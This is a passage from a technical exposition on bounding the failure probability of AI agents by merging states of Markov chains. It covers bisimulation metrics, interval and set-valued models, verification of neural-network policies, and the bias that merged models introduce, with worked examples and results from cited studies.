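For the degrading agent, V(r) = 0.09/0.19 ≈ 0.47 and V(c) ≈ 0.22. The difference is 0.25, so the distance of 0.32 is a valid but slightly loose bound. It is loose because the label-based metric puts pairs like c and F at distance 1, even though an agent in c will probably fail later and V(c) partly counts that failure. The reward-based metric also counts later failure. With a reward of 1 for failure, it puts c and r 0.25 apart, exactly the difference in V.

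### What the discount factor hides

With γ = 0.9, a failure at step 50 has a weight of 0.9^50, or about 0.005, and a failure at step 100 has a weight of about 0.00003. An agent that always fails at step 100 is therefore only about 0.00003 away from one that never fails.

The same thing happens when failures are rare and spread out. Take one agent that never fails and another that fails with probability 0.001 at each step. Within 1,000 steps, their failure probabilities are 0 and 0.632. The distance between them depends heavily on γ:

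| Discount factor γ | Distance between the two agents |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 0.500 |
| 0.9999 | 0.909 |

A discounted distance also gives a guarantee for a fixed horizon. If the copies' labels first differ at or before step k, that difference counts for at least γ^k, so the probabilities of failing within k steps differ by at most d(s, t)/γ^k. For γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, this bound is about 194 times the distance, so guaranteeing that the probabilities differ by at most 0.01 would require a distance of about 0.00005 or less.

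Raising γ to 1 − 1/k reduces the multiplier to about 2.7. But there is a more direct method for a claim with a known horizon, which is to set γ = 1 and run the recursion for exactly k rounds. The result is the smallest probability, over all ways of linking the copies, that their labels differ at some point in the first k steps. The failure probabilities within k steps can't differ by more than that. For c and r, the recursion gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^k):

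| Steps | True difference in failure probability | k rounds of the recursion | ε-bisimulation bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.336 | 0.410 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.446 | 0.651 |
| 50 | 0.029 | 0.500 | 0.995 |

The ε-bisimulation bound assumes that the copies risk separating at every step, while the metric also accounts for the chance that they meet. Under the optimal plan, the copies from c and r move into the same state with probability 0.1 per step and separate with probability 0.1. Once they have met, they can stay together forever.

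### The undiscounted metric and its jumps

The undiscounted metric comes from setting γ = 1 and running the recursion forever. It is defined as the smallest solution of the fixed-point equation, which can now have several for the same reason as the equation for the probability of ever failing. The distance between two states is the lowest achievable probability that two linked copies ever show different labels. It bounds the difference in failure probability at every horizon, including an unlimited one. The distance between c and r is 0.5, even though the agent is certain to fail eventually from both.

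Without the discount, the distance can jump when a probability changes only slightly. For the two coins described earlier, it jumps from 0 to 1. Fatmi and colleagues give another example, in which two people toss coins forever. One coin is fair, and the other shows tails with probability ½ + ε. The distance is 0 when ε = 0 and 1 for any positive ε. If each player scores a point for tails and loses one for heads, the fair coin's score swings up and down without limit, while the biased coin's score climbs to infinity.

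An agent that switches at random between two harmless modes could produce the same jump if the modes have different labels. If only failure were labelled, the distance would stay at 0 because the agent cannot fail. This is another reason for an auditor to label as little as possible.

The distance between two states can also jump when they were never bisimilar. In their 2026 study of continuity, Fatmi and colleagues describe a state that is 0.05 away from each of two others. An analyst who accepts an error of 0.1 could analyse the first state and reuse the answer for both. But if one transition probability is slightly wrong, the distance to one of the two grows in proportion to the error, while the distance to the other jumps to 1. The probability of eventually reaching a target then differs by more than 0.1.

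They also prove when the distance can jump. Two linked copies can show different labels, meet in the same state, or continue forever with matching labels without meeting. Only the last outcome is sensitive to tiny errors, which can eventually make the labels differ if repeated forever. If the distance between two states is δ, their copies meet with probability at most 1 − δ, however they are linked. The distance cannot jump if and only if some linking reaches that limit. When δ = 0, this condition is robust bisimilarity. The states c and r satisfy the condition with δ = 0.5, because their copies can be linked so that they meet with probability 0.5 and otherwise show different labels. Small errors in the degrading agent's transition probabilities therefore change the distance only slightly.

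A polynomial-time algorithm decides whether each pair of states is safe from jumps. Only 8.3% of pairs were safe in one 173-state model of a file-transfer protocol, but every pair was safe in several other benchmarks.

The difference also matters for the size of exact models. In 2025, Fatmi and colleagues merged standard benchmark models twice, once by ordinary bisimilarity and once by robust bisimilarity:

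| Model | States | Blocks, ordinary | Blocks, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds anonymity protocol | 111,294 | 81 | 38,770 |
| File-transfer protocol | 5,192 | 16 | 2,765 |
| Set isolation algorithm | 8,196 | 19 | 27 |
| Oscillators | 6,436 | 5,148 | 5,149 |

For the Crowds model, most of the compression depends on the probabilities being exactly right. The robust version also took 49 minutes to compute, compared with 0.2 seconds for the ordinary one. But the test is strict, because it allows for errors that add transitions the real system does not have.

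Discounted metrics change continuously with the transition probabilities. With γ = 0.9, the distance between the agent that never fails and the one that fails with a tiny probability per step goes to zero as that probability does. The discount causes both this continuity and the neglect of late failures, because it gives later steps less weight. For a claim about k steps, the k-round recursion avoids both the discontinuity and the neglect of late failures, since it has no discount and a tiny error per step can accumulate over only k steps.

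### From distances to blocks

Ferns and colleagues cluster states into blocks. They pick a seed state, group it with the unassigned states within distance ε of it, then repeat with a new seed from the states that are left. By the triangle inequality, any two states in a block are at most 2ε apart. This prevents the drift that occurs when an analyst merges every pair of ε-bisimilar states. In the earlier example with 101 intermediate states, neighbours are 0.01 apart in the undiscounted metric, but the first and last are 1 apart, so no block can contain both if ε is below 0.5. However, the blocks depend on the choice of seeds.

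The merged model then averages the transitions of the states in each block. Let g(s) be the average distance from s to the members of its own block. The model's discounted failure probability for that block differs from V(s) by at most

$$g(s)+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\max_u g(u).$$

The first term arises because states in the same block have different values. The second arises because the model's values for the blocks it moves to next are also slightly wrong, as are those at every later step. Since g never exceeds 2ε, the total is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.999, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires an ε of at most five in a million.

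On a five-by-five grid world, the bound with average distances was much tighter than 2ε/(1 − γ) and closely followed the shape of the true error, though it became looser as γ rose. For the degrading agent, the bound is useless. Merging c and r with equal weights gives an average distance of 0.16 and a bound of 1.6, but the error in a probability can't exceed 1.

Comparing the full chain directly with the merged model gives a better bound. Calo and colleagues point out that the definition of these metrics also works for two processes with different state spaces, though most researchers use them only to compare states within one process. The merged model with equal weights fails with probability 0.05 per step. The distance between its working block and the full chain is 0.28 if the agent starts in c and 0.24 if it starts in r. The model's discounted failure probability is 0.31, so the true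 errors are 0.09 for c and 0.16 for r. The direct comparison overstates both errors but, unlike the clustering bound, is still informative.

### The cost of computing the metric

Each round of the recursion solves a transport problem for every pair of states. Ferns and colleagues estimate that a round takes time of order n⁴ log n for n states under a fixed policy. For Gross and Spieker's obstacle-avoidance chain, which has 15,625 states, n⁴ alone is about 6 × 10¹⁶. Reaching an accuracy of 0.01 takes 44 rounds with γ = 0.9 and about 4,600 with γ = 0.999.

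Ferns and colleagues also tried a shortcut that finds the bisimilar states first, treats all other pairs as completely different, and applies the equation once. In their experiments, the shortcut was 100 to 10,000 times faster. But it puts c and r 0.81 apart instead of 0.32, and for large γ the clusters on the grid changed abruptly from single states to one block containing every state.

The undiscounted metric is no easier to compute. The program that Fatmi and colleagues used took 156 seconds for a file-transfer model with 143 states, and 312 seconds for another model with only 41 states. Memory limited the size of the models they could handle.

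Faster methods came from optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies transport plans. In 2024, Calo and colleagues showed that the bisimulation metric is a transport distance between the two processes' entire random histories. The plan must be "bicausal", meaning that neither copy's next move can depend on the other's future. A plan for infinite histories is too large to store, so they replace it with a table of the discounted frequency of each possible joint move by the linked copies. Finding the best table is a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear.

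They solve it with an algorithm called Sinkhorn Value Iteration. It starts with the two chains moving independently. In each round, it shifts probability towards joint moves that lead to smaller distances, then corrects the plan to match one chain's transition probabilities, alternating between the two chains. For distances between 0 and 1, the number of rounds that guarantees an accuracy of ε grows like 1/((1 − γ)³ε²), so moving from γ = 0.9 to 0.999 multiplies it by a million. The guarantee assumes that the algorithm solves an inner set of equations exactly in each round, but a single update worked about as well in the experiments.

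An advantage of this approach for safety work is that the bound on failure still holds if the analyst stops the algorithm early, provided they evaluate the linking it returns exactly. That linking is a valid way of linking the copies, and any valid linking gives a value at least as large as the true distance. The older recursion approaches the distance from below, so an analyst who stops after n rounds must add γ^n to the result.

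The linear programme's size is still a problem, because it has a variable for each pair of transitions. Comparing the obstacle-avoidance chain with itself requires about 8 × 10¹¹ variables, or several terabytes of data, even with all impossible moves removed.

### Estimating the metric from samples

All these methods need the transition probabilities. *Distances for Markov chains from sample streams* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the linear programme so that it needs only observed transitions. Each iteration of the paper's algorithm, SOMCOT, uses one sampled transition from each chain. For chains with m and n states, it needs on the order of mn(m + n)/ε² iterations to reach an accuracy of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

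This was the first method with such a guarantee, but it requires a lot of data and computation. Comparing the obstacle-avoidance chain with a 100-block model to within 0.01 would take on the order of 10¹⁴ samples, and each iteration would update about 2 × 10¹² entries. The method also requires recognising when the agent returns to a state. That rules out language-model agents whose state is their full text history, since long histories almost never repeat.

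*Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (Calo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the metric to build the small chain as well as to judge it. The analyst fixes the number of blocks, and the program adjusts the small chain's transition probabilities to reduce its distance from the full chain. It alternates between running SOMCOT and changing the probabilities slightly in the direction that reduces the distance fastest. Finding this direction takes little computation, because SOMCOT already produces most of the quantities needed.

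The method also produces a soft assignment, in which each original state belongs to several blocks with different probabilities. If the distance reaches zero, assigning every state to its most probable block gives an exact merged model. The program may converge to a suboptimal model, but the distance is still a valid error bound if it is estimated accurately.

### When a neural network learns the metric

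For large or continuous state spaces, researchers in reinforcement learning usually train a neural network to approximate the metric. The network, called an encoder, turns each state into a vector φ(s). *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes the typical training goal, which is to minimise the average of

$$\big(\|\phi(s)-\phi(t)\|-d(s,t)\big)^2$$

over pairs of states, so that the distance between two vectors matches the bisimulation distance.

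Learning the distance with a neural network gives up the guarantee. The bound on failure holds only if the learned distance never underestimates the true one, but training penalises overestimates and underestimates alike, and only on average. Suppose one pair of states in 10,000 has a true distance of 1 and the network maps both states to the same point. If every other distance is correct, the average squared error is only 0.0001. Yet that pair could be a harmless state and one from which failure is certain at the next step. Average-case losses of learned latent models have the same weakness. Calo and colleagues (2025) state that metrics learned with deep networks lack the theoretical guarantees of the original metrics.

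Training can also fail more visibly. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that DBC, a widely used method from 2021, is prone to "explosions" and "collapses" of its vectors. After a collapse, all states look alike, including safe and dangerous ones. DBC also assumes that next-state distributions are Gaussian. A Gaussian has a single peak, so it poorly describes an agent that nearly always behaves normally but occasionally fails.

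*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repairs parts of the theory. It defines a revised metric and proves that this metric bounds differences in value under the current policy. It also lets a weight in the metric change during training and shows that the calculation still converges under a suitable assumption. These theorems apply to the exact solution of the equations and do not bound how far a trained network is from it.

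Most learned metrics also compare rewards, and the reward may not reflect the failure an auditor cares about. Suppose a delivery robot earns a point per parcel and loses nothing when it damages a wall. Two states with the same prospects for delivering parcels then have distance 0, even if the robot is much more likely to damage the wall from one than from the other, and a perfectly trained encoder would merge them. To make the metric relevant to safety, the analyst has to account for the failure in the reward or the labels before training.

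## Interval models that never understate the risk

An interval model directly gives the upper limit on failure probability required for a safety claim, whereas the methods so far calculate an estimate and then add an error bound. The model keeps the partition but replaces each averaged transition probability with the range of values found among the states of the block. The analyst then calculates the highest failure probability that these ranges allow. The result is never below the true value, whether or not the partition is lumpable, and the analyst does not have to choose any weights.

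### The worst case within the intervals

Let P(s, C) be the total probability of moving from state s into block C. The interval for moves from block B to block C runs from the lowest to the highest value over the states of B:

$$l(B,C)=\min_{s\in B}P(s,C),\qquad u(B,C)=\max_{s\in B}P(s,C).$$

The result is an interval Markov chain, which *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023) describes as a whole space of Markov chains. An imaginary adversary chooses among them. Each time the model is in B, the adversary picks a distribution γ over the next block. Every entry of γ must lie within its interval, and the entries must sum to 1. If Γ_B is the set of distributions that meet these conditions, the worst-case probability of failing within k steps is

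$$z_k(B)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } B \text{ is unsafe}\\0&\text{if } B \text{ is safe and } k=0\\\max_{\gamma\in\Gamma_B}\sum_C\gamma(C)\,z_{k-1}(C)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is the earlier recursion for the failure probability with a maximum added. A minimum in its place gives a lower limit.

The maximum failure probability is easy to compute. The program gives every block its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the rest in order of danger, filling the most dangerous block to its upper limit before moving to the next, until none is left. Suppose the next block can be D, M or S, with intervals [0.1, 0.3], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.7], and the failure probabilities from these blocks are 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The lower limits use up 0.6. Of the remaining 0.4, D gets 0.2, which brings it to its upper limit, and M gets the other 0.2. The worst distribution is therefore (0.3, 0.4, 0.3),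 and its failure probability is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.19.

For the degrading agent, the interval from W to F is [0, 0.1], because a sound agent cannot fail at the next step and a degraded one fails with probability 0.1. The upper limit on the probability of failure within k steps is 1 − 0.9^k, because the adversary can pick 0.1 every time. The lower limit is zero for every k, because the adversary can also pick 0 every time.

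| Steps | Lower limit | True value, starting sound | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.410 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.966 | 0.995 |

The upper limits are the true failure probabilities of an agent that starts degraded, so no smaller limits would be correct for every starting state in W. The merged model with all its weight on r gave the same numbers, but the analyst had to know which state was the most dangerous. The recursion here finds the worst case without that knowledge.

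### Why the limit holds without the Markov property

The upper limit holds even though the merged process is generally not a Markov chain. The proof uses the fact that a weighted average always lies within the range of the values averaged.

Suppose an observer has seen a history h of blocks that ends in B. Given this history, the agent is in each state s of B with some probability w_h(s), which nobody needs to know. The full chain has the Markov property, so the probability that the next block is C is

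$$\Pr(C\mid h)=\sum_{s\in B}w_h(s)\,P(s,C).$$

This average lies between l(B, C) and u(B, C), and summing it over all blocks C gives 1. The averages therefore form a distribution in Γ_B, so the adversary could have chosen the true distribution.

Now let f_k(h) be the true probability of failing within the next k steps, given h. The claim is that f_k(h) ≤ z_k(B). For k = 0, both sides are 1 if B is unsafe and 0 otherwise. If the claim holds for k steps and B is safe, then

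$$f_{k+1}(h)=\sum_C\Pr(C\mid h)\,f_k(hC)\le\sum_C\Pr(C\mid h)\,z_k(C)\le z_{k+1}(B),$$

where hC is the history h followed by C. The last step holds because the adversary's choice is at least as bad as the true distribution. By induction the claim holds for every horizon, and letting k grow extends it to the probability of ever failing.

In the running example, the probability of failing at the next step rises the longer the agent has been working, but it stays within [0, 0.1]. The adversary must therefore be free to pick a new distribution each time the model visits a state. Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues (2018) interpret the intervals this way in *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)*.

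In *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Verification of Stochastic Systems*, Meng and Liu (2022) report that several earlier papers asserted this result without proof for broad classes of temporal properties. They prove it for all ω-regular properties, which include requirements on infinite runs such as "the robot returns to its charger again and again". They also prove an approximate converse. However small an extra disturbance one adds to the real system, some interval model allows only probabilities that the disturbed system could produce. In principle, an analyst can therefore remove almost all the looseness by using enough blocks.

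The requirement that γ sums to 1 is easy to overlook. In the appendix to their 2022 paper, Bacci and Parker let the adversary take the upper end of every interval at once. In the example with D, M and S, those upper ends would sum to 1.6. Their theorem still holds, because the adversary can use the true probabilities instead.

The proof only needs the transition probabilities to stay within the intervals, so an interval model can remain valid after changes that void a lumpability result. For the agent that can work fast or carefully, intervals calculated over both actions and both conditions put the probability of failing at the next step between 0.005 and 0.10 under any policy, even one that uses the agent's whole history. The upper limit of 0.410 for five steps holds after any retraining that leaves the actions and the environment unchanged. But because this limit covers every policy, it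 is more than four times the 0.096 for the policy that takes more care when degraded.

### States that nobody has sampled

The intervals must cover every state in the block, including states that no test has visited. Suppose an analyst estimates the interval from W to F using logs in which the agent was always sound. The logs contain no failures, so the estimated interval is [0, 0] and the upper limit is zero at every horizon. A margin for sampling error does not fix this, because it covers only chance variation among the states in the logs, and a degraded agent may behave quite differently.

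An analyst who has a mathematical model of the environment can search a whole region for its lowest and highest probabilities. If no model is available, the analyst needs another way to relate the sampled states to the rest of the region. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) assumes a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly outcomes can change with the starting state. If two starting states are a distance d apart and are subject to the same random noise, each coordinate of their next states differs by at most L × d.

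The method divides the state space into a grid of cells and widens each observed next state into a box large enough to contain the next state of every point in the starting cell under the same noise. The share of boxes that lie entirely inside a target cell gives a lower limit on the transition probability, and the share that touch the cell gives an upper limit. A Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, then accounts for the limited number of samples. With probability at least 1 − β over the data, all the intervals simultaneously contain the true transition probabilities for every state in every cell.

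The guarantee depends on the assumed constant. If a neural policy switches abruptly between actions, the constant may have to be so large that the boxes cover much of the grid. For an agent built on a language model, no one has a usable constant. Changing one word of its context can change its next action completely, and a block such as "the stove is off and the agent is in the kitchen" contains more possible texts than anyone could check. Intervals estimated statistically from such an agent's logs lack this guarantee.

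### How splitting blocks tightens the limit

An upper limit can exceed the true risk from every state in the block. For the agent that recovers with probability 0.05 when degraded, the interval from W to F is still [0, 0.1], so the upper limit for five steps is still 0.410, although the true risk is at most 0.375 from either state. The limit is higher because the adversary can treat the agent as degraded at every step, even though the real agent sometimes recovers.

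Splitting W removes this error, at the cost of returning to the full chain. The agent that wears out in ten stages, each of which it leaves with probability 0.1 per step, shows what a partial split achieves. Divide the stages into m blocks of consecutive stages. Only the last stage of a block leads out of it, so the probability of leaving a block at the next step lies between 0 and 0.1, or is exactly 0.1 if the block has a single stage. In the worst case it is always 0.1, and the agent fails once m moves have occurred:

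| Working blocks | Upper limit for 50 steps, starting at stage one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.966 |
| 3 | 0.888 |
| 5 | 0.569 |
| 8 | 0.122 |
| 10 (the full chain) | 0.025 |

The second split barely lowers the limit, but the last few splits remove most of its remaining value. The position of the block boundaries makes no difference for this agent.

In other models, the location of a wide interval matters, because the interval raises the calculated risk only if the adversary can use it to move the agent somewhere more dangerous. Suppose an agent alternates between two modes and fails with probability 0.0001 per step in one and 0.0002 in the other. If the probability of switching modes is known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.5, the upper limit on the probability of failure within 1,000 steps is below 0.182. Applying the ε-bisimulation bound to the same blocks with a tolerance of 0.4 would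 give almost 1. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) explain in *Beyond Interval MDPs* that methods that calculate the error separately and combine it with the result afterwards tend to be too cautious, whereas intervals build the error into the model. A refinement program should therefore split blocks whose intervals affect the risk, and can leave the rest coarse.

### Decision processes and games

Intervals discard information about which probabilities occur together. Suppose a block contains states s and t. From s, the agent moves to D₁ with probability 0.3 and to S₁ with probability 0.7. From t, it moves to D₂ and S₂ with the same probabilities. Failure is certain from D₁ and D₂, and impossible from S₁ and S₂. Each of the four intervals starts at zero, so the adversary can put 0.3 on both D₁ and D₂. The interval model therefore gives a failure probability of 0.6, although the true value is 0.3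 from either state.

An analyst can avoid this by turning the block into a state of a Markov decision process. The adversary then picks a member state and must use all of that state's transition probabilities unchanged, which gives 0.3. This model is never looser than the interval model for the same partition, but the analyst has to store every distinct row of probabilities instead of two numbers per pair of blocks.

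In an interval Markov decision process, someone first makes a choice, and an adversary then picks probabilities within the intervals for that choice. In Bacci and Parker's 2022 method, the choice is which part of a region the agent is in, and the adversary makes that choice too. In work on designing controllers, the choice is the controller's action, which the designer picks to keep the agent safe.

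A two-player game keeps such opposing choices separate. Suppose that an operator, rather than a fixed policy, decides whether the agent in the earlier example works fast or carefully. If one adversary controls both the pace and the agent's condition, the model shows only that the probability of failure per step lies between 0.005 and 0.10. In the game, the operator picks the pace and the adversary picks the condition. The probability then stays between 0.005 and 0.02 if the operator always chooses careful work, and between 0.02 and 0.10 if the operator always chooses fast work. Careful work therefore keeps the risk of failing within five steps to at most 0.096, a bound that the single-adversary model cannot provide.

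*Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (2011) uses two-player games to abstract probabilistic programs that contain open choices. When the policy is fixed and the environment's probabilities are known, the only unknown is which member state the agent is in, so a decision process or an interval model is enough.

### Verifying neural policies

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) applied worst-case abstraction to policies learned by neural networks. Its method, MOSAIC, handles networks that always choose the same action in a given state. The randomness comes instead from faults. In the experiments, each action has a 0.2 probability of running twice instead of once.

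A region in MOSAIC is a box in the continuous state space. The program calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output over the box. If it cannot tell from these bounds which action the network chooses, it cuts the box in half and tries again. Within a part where the network always picks the same action, the probabilities are exactly 0.8 and 0.2, so a decision process needs no probability intervals. The adversary chooses only which part the agent is in. The program then finds a box that contains every possible next state and repeats these steps up to the horizon.

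Bacci and Parker tested two tasks over seven steps. In the first, the agent balances a pendulum, whose state has two coordinates. The abstractions for this task had up to about 160,000 states and took roughly 50 minutes. In the second, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the state has four coordinates. Those abstractions had up to about 75,000 states and took roughly 30 minutes. For some starting regions of the pendulum, the upper limit on the failure probability was zero. The program then split starting regions whose limits were too high, over 50 rounds, which revealed further safe regions and raised the number of states to about 225,000.

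Their 2022 paper extends the method to policies that choose actions at random. An action's probability can then vary continuously within a region, so the model needs intervals instead of exact probabilities. A solver finds the lowest and highest score that the network gives each action over the region, and the program converts these scores into limits on the action's probability. If the range for any action is wider than a chosen threshold, the program samples 1,000 points in the region, looks for the cut that best separates high from low probabilities, and splits the region there.

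The three test systems were small:

- A paddle keeps a ball bouncing. The state is the ball's height and speed, and failure means that the ball stops.
- A car follows another that drives at 28 metres per second. It starts 3 to 10 metres behind and must not hit it.
- A pendulum starts almost upright and must stay where the agent can still recover it.

The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The table shows selected results. "Reuse" means the program replaced a new region with an earlier one that contained it, which saves time but can loosen the limit.

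| System | Steps | Shape of regions | Widest range allowed | Reuse | Upper limit on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, small starting region | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 33 |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | no | 0.006 | 91 |
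| Car | 7 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Car | 7 | octagons | 0.5 | yes | 0.12 | 30 |
| Car | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | yes | 0.078 | 60 |
| Car | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.057 | 71 |

Every figure is a valid upper limit, so the smallest one for each system shows how loose the others are. The car's true failure probability is at most 0.031, so the limit of 0.62 is at least twenty times too high. For the ball with the large starting region, switching from rectangles to octagons lowered the limit from 0.63 to zero in about the same time. More complicated shapes did not help further. On the car, shapes fitted to the policy's decision boundaries usually gave looser limits than octagons, perhaps because they grouped large areas that came to overlap the unsafe region.

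The main weakness is the short horizons. Each run was limited to three hours, and the program typically could not handle more than the listed number of steps in that time. The results also do not show how close the best upper bounds are to the true failure probability. The corresponding minimum is not necessarily a lower bound, because a region counts as failed if any point in it is a failure.

Later work by Gross and Spieker avoids regions by building the exact chain of states that the policy can reach. This works with any network that has no memory of earlier states, but the state space must be finite and small enough to enumerate. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes methods such as PT-LiRPA, from 2025, which bound the probability that a policy picks an unsafe action somewhere in a region. These methods scale better, but each bound covers only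 a single decision, so proving a claim about failure within k steps would still require combining many bounds.

### Models tighter than intervals

In continuous systems, Gracia and Lahijanian reduce the looseness by tracking the random noise. In their example, the noise falls into one of five ranges with probability 0.2 each. From the first of six regions, the first range leads to region 1 or 2, the second to region 2 or 3, and so on up to region 5 or 6. An interval model keeps only bounds on each region's probability, which are 0 to 0.2 for regions 1 and 6 and 0 to 0.4 for the rest. The adversary can therefore put 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 on the first three regions, even though the fifth noise range always leads to region 5 or 6. If failure were certain from regions 2 and 3 and impossible from the others, the interval model would give a failure probability of up to 0.8. Tracking the noise would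 lower this to 0.6, because only three of the five ranges can lead to regions 2 and 3.

Their alternative, a set-valued Markov decision process, assigns probability 0.2 to each pair of regions and lets the adversary choose only within the pair. If p(c) is the probability of noise range c, and q(B, c) is the set of blocks it can lead to from B, the worst-case recursion for failure becomes

$$z_{k+1}(B)=\sum_c p(c)\max_{C\in q(B,c)}z_k(C).$$

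Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same regions and noise ranges, this model is never looser than an interval model, even if the analyst adds limits on the combined probability of any groups of regions.

They measured the gains on models of a steered vehicle and of a building whose rooms need to stay at the right temperature. The system succeeds if it reaches its goal without entering a forbidden region. The gap in the table is the average difference between the upper and lower limits on the probability of success.

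| System | Regions | Gap, intervals | Gap, sets | Solving time, intervals | Solving time, sets | Memory, intervals | Memory, sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 2 coordinates | 5,626 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 16.9 min | 4.5 min | 0.58 GB | 0.21 GB |
| Vehicle, 3 coordinates | 27,001 | 0.497 | 0.260 | 6.8 min | 24.4 min | 0.55 GB | 0.96 GB |
| Building, 4 rooms | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 1.1 min | 6.8 min | 0.20 GB | 0.54 GB |

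The building has a fixed controller, so it is the closest of the three to checking a trained policy. Over a random sample of starting regions, the average upper bound on the probability of not succeeding fell from 0.143 to 0.025. In simulations, the controller almost always succeeded. The gain grew with the number of rooms, but so did the extra time and memory, because the sets overlap more in higher dimensions. Interval models with added limits on groups of regions were less practical. On the vehicle with three coordinates, two of the three models of this kind were still unsolved after six hours.

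### The cost of more dimensions

The main objection to all these methods is that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of state coordinates. A grid with κ cells along each of n axes has κ^n cells, and an interval model stores two numbers for each pair of cells and each action, or 2κ^(2n) per action. With 20 cells per axis and four coordinates, that is 51 billion numbers per action, and halving the width of the cells multiplies the total by 256. Splitting cells only where necessary helps in easy cases, but *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* points out that in the worst case it requires exponentially many checks of the network. Policies with internal memory are harder still. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that methods which divide up the memory scale exponentially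 with its dimension, so they work only for small networks.

One way to reduce storage is to store the probabilities for each coordinate separately. If, given the current state and action, the noise affects each coordinate independently, the probability of entering a cell is the product of one probability per coordinate. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, keep intervals only for these per-coordinate probabilities. With n coordinates and κ cells per axis, this takes 2nκ^(n+1) numbers per action. For four coordinates and 20 cells per axis, the total falls from 51 billion to 26 million.

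The limits also become tighter, because the adversary has to choose a consistent distribution for each coordinate and cannot adjust every cell separately. Mathiesen and colleagues guaranteed a success probability above 0.95 on systems with six and seven coordinates where existing methods gave only trivial limits. Nazeri and colleagues applied the same idea to sampled data, which left them fewer probabilities to estimate. In tests with at most four coordinates, their guaranteed success probabilities were up to 25 percentage points higher than those of an ordinary interval model, and their method used up to 23 times less memory.

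This reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. The number of cells is still κ^n, which is 1.28 billion for seven coordinates with 20 cells each, so high-dimensional systems still need coarse grids. Independence can also fail for the policies that Bacci and Parker study, because when a policy picks a push at random, the same push changes both the angle and the speed of the pendulum. An extension by Mathiesen and colleagues to mixtures of distributions might cover this case, with one component for each action, weighted by its probability under the policy.

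Another approach avoids regions altogether. A stochastic barrier function assigns a number to every state so that its value at the starting state is an upper bound on the probability of ever leaving the safe set. Finding one does not require a grid, but Mathiesen and colleagues note that the resulting bounds tend to be looser than those from abstractions.

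## How the loss of the Markov property biases failure probabilities

Most merged models have a single probability for each transition instead of an interval, and analysts usually estimate it by counting transitions in logs. This estimate is an average over the states of a block. A model built from such averages can match the logs almost perfectly and still give a failure probability that is far too low or far too high over a longer run, because the merged model has lost the Markov property. The direction of the error depends on how the hazard changes over time, where the hazard is the probability of failing at the next step given no failure so far.

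### How history reveals the agent's position inside a block

Leakage means that the next block depends on earlier blocks, even for an observer who knows the current one. Write B_t for the block at step t. A block B leaks if there are two possible histories h and h′, both ending in B, and some block C for which

$$\Pr(B_{t+1}=C\mid h)\neq\Pr(B_{t+1}=C\mid h').$$

The two histories may differ in length, so a dependence on how long the agent has been in B also counts.

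The full chain has no memory, so the next block's dependence on earlier blocks can only come from merging states. It arises because earlier blocks carry information about which state of the current block B the agent is in, and the states of B have different probabilities of moving to each block. Both conditions are necessary. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the extreme case of a single block that contains every state. History still changes the probabilities of the individual states, but it can't affect the next block because there is only one.

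*Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators* (Banse, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A point moves around a circle, advancing at each step by a quarter turn plus a random extra of at most a twentieth of a turn. An observer sees only whether the point is in A₁, which is one quarter of the circle, or A₂, which is the other three quarters. Over a long run, a third of the steps that start in A₂ end in A₁. But a point that has just come from A₁ cannot return at the next step, because most of A₂ is still ahead of it. A merged model that gives the move from A₂ to A₁ a fixed probability of 1/3 therefore allows the sequence A₁, A₂, A₁, which never occurs.

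The correct transition probabilities for a merged state can also depend on past actions, as *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds when it merges two states of a decision process.

### A hazard that rises

Suppose an analyst has a very large number of five-step logs of the degrading agent. Each log starts in the sound state c and records only whether the agent is working. The natural estimate of the hazard is the number of failures divided by the number of steps that start in W.

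A run contains 4.910 such steps on average, 4.095 in c and 0.815 in the degraded state r. The agent therefore spends 16.6% of its working time in r, and the estimated hazard is 0.0166 per step. This is the merged model used earlier to illustrate the error bounds.

| Steps | Merged model | True failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 0.154 | 0.264 |
| 20 | 0.284 | 0.608 |
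| 50 | 0.567 | 0.966 |

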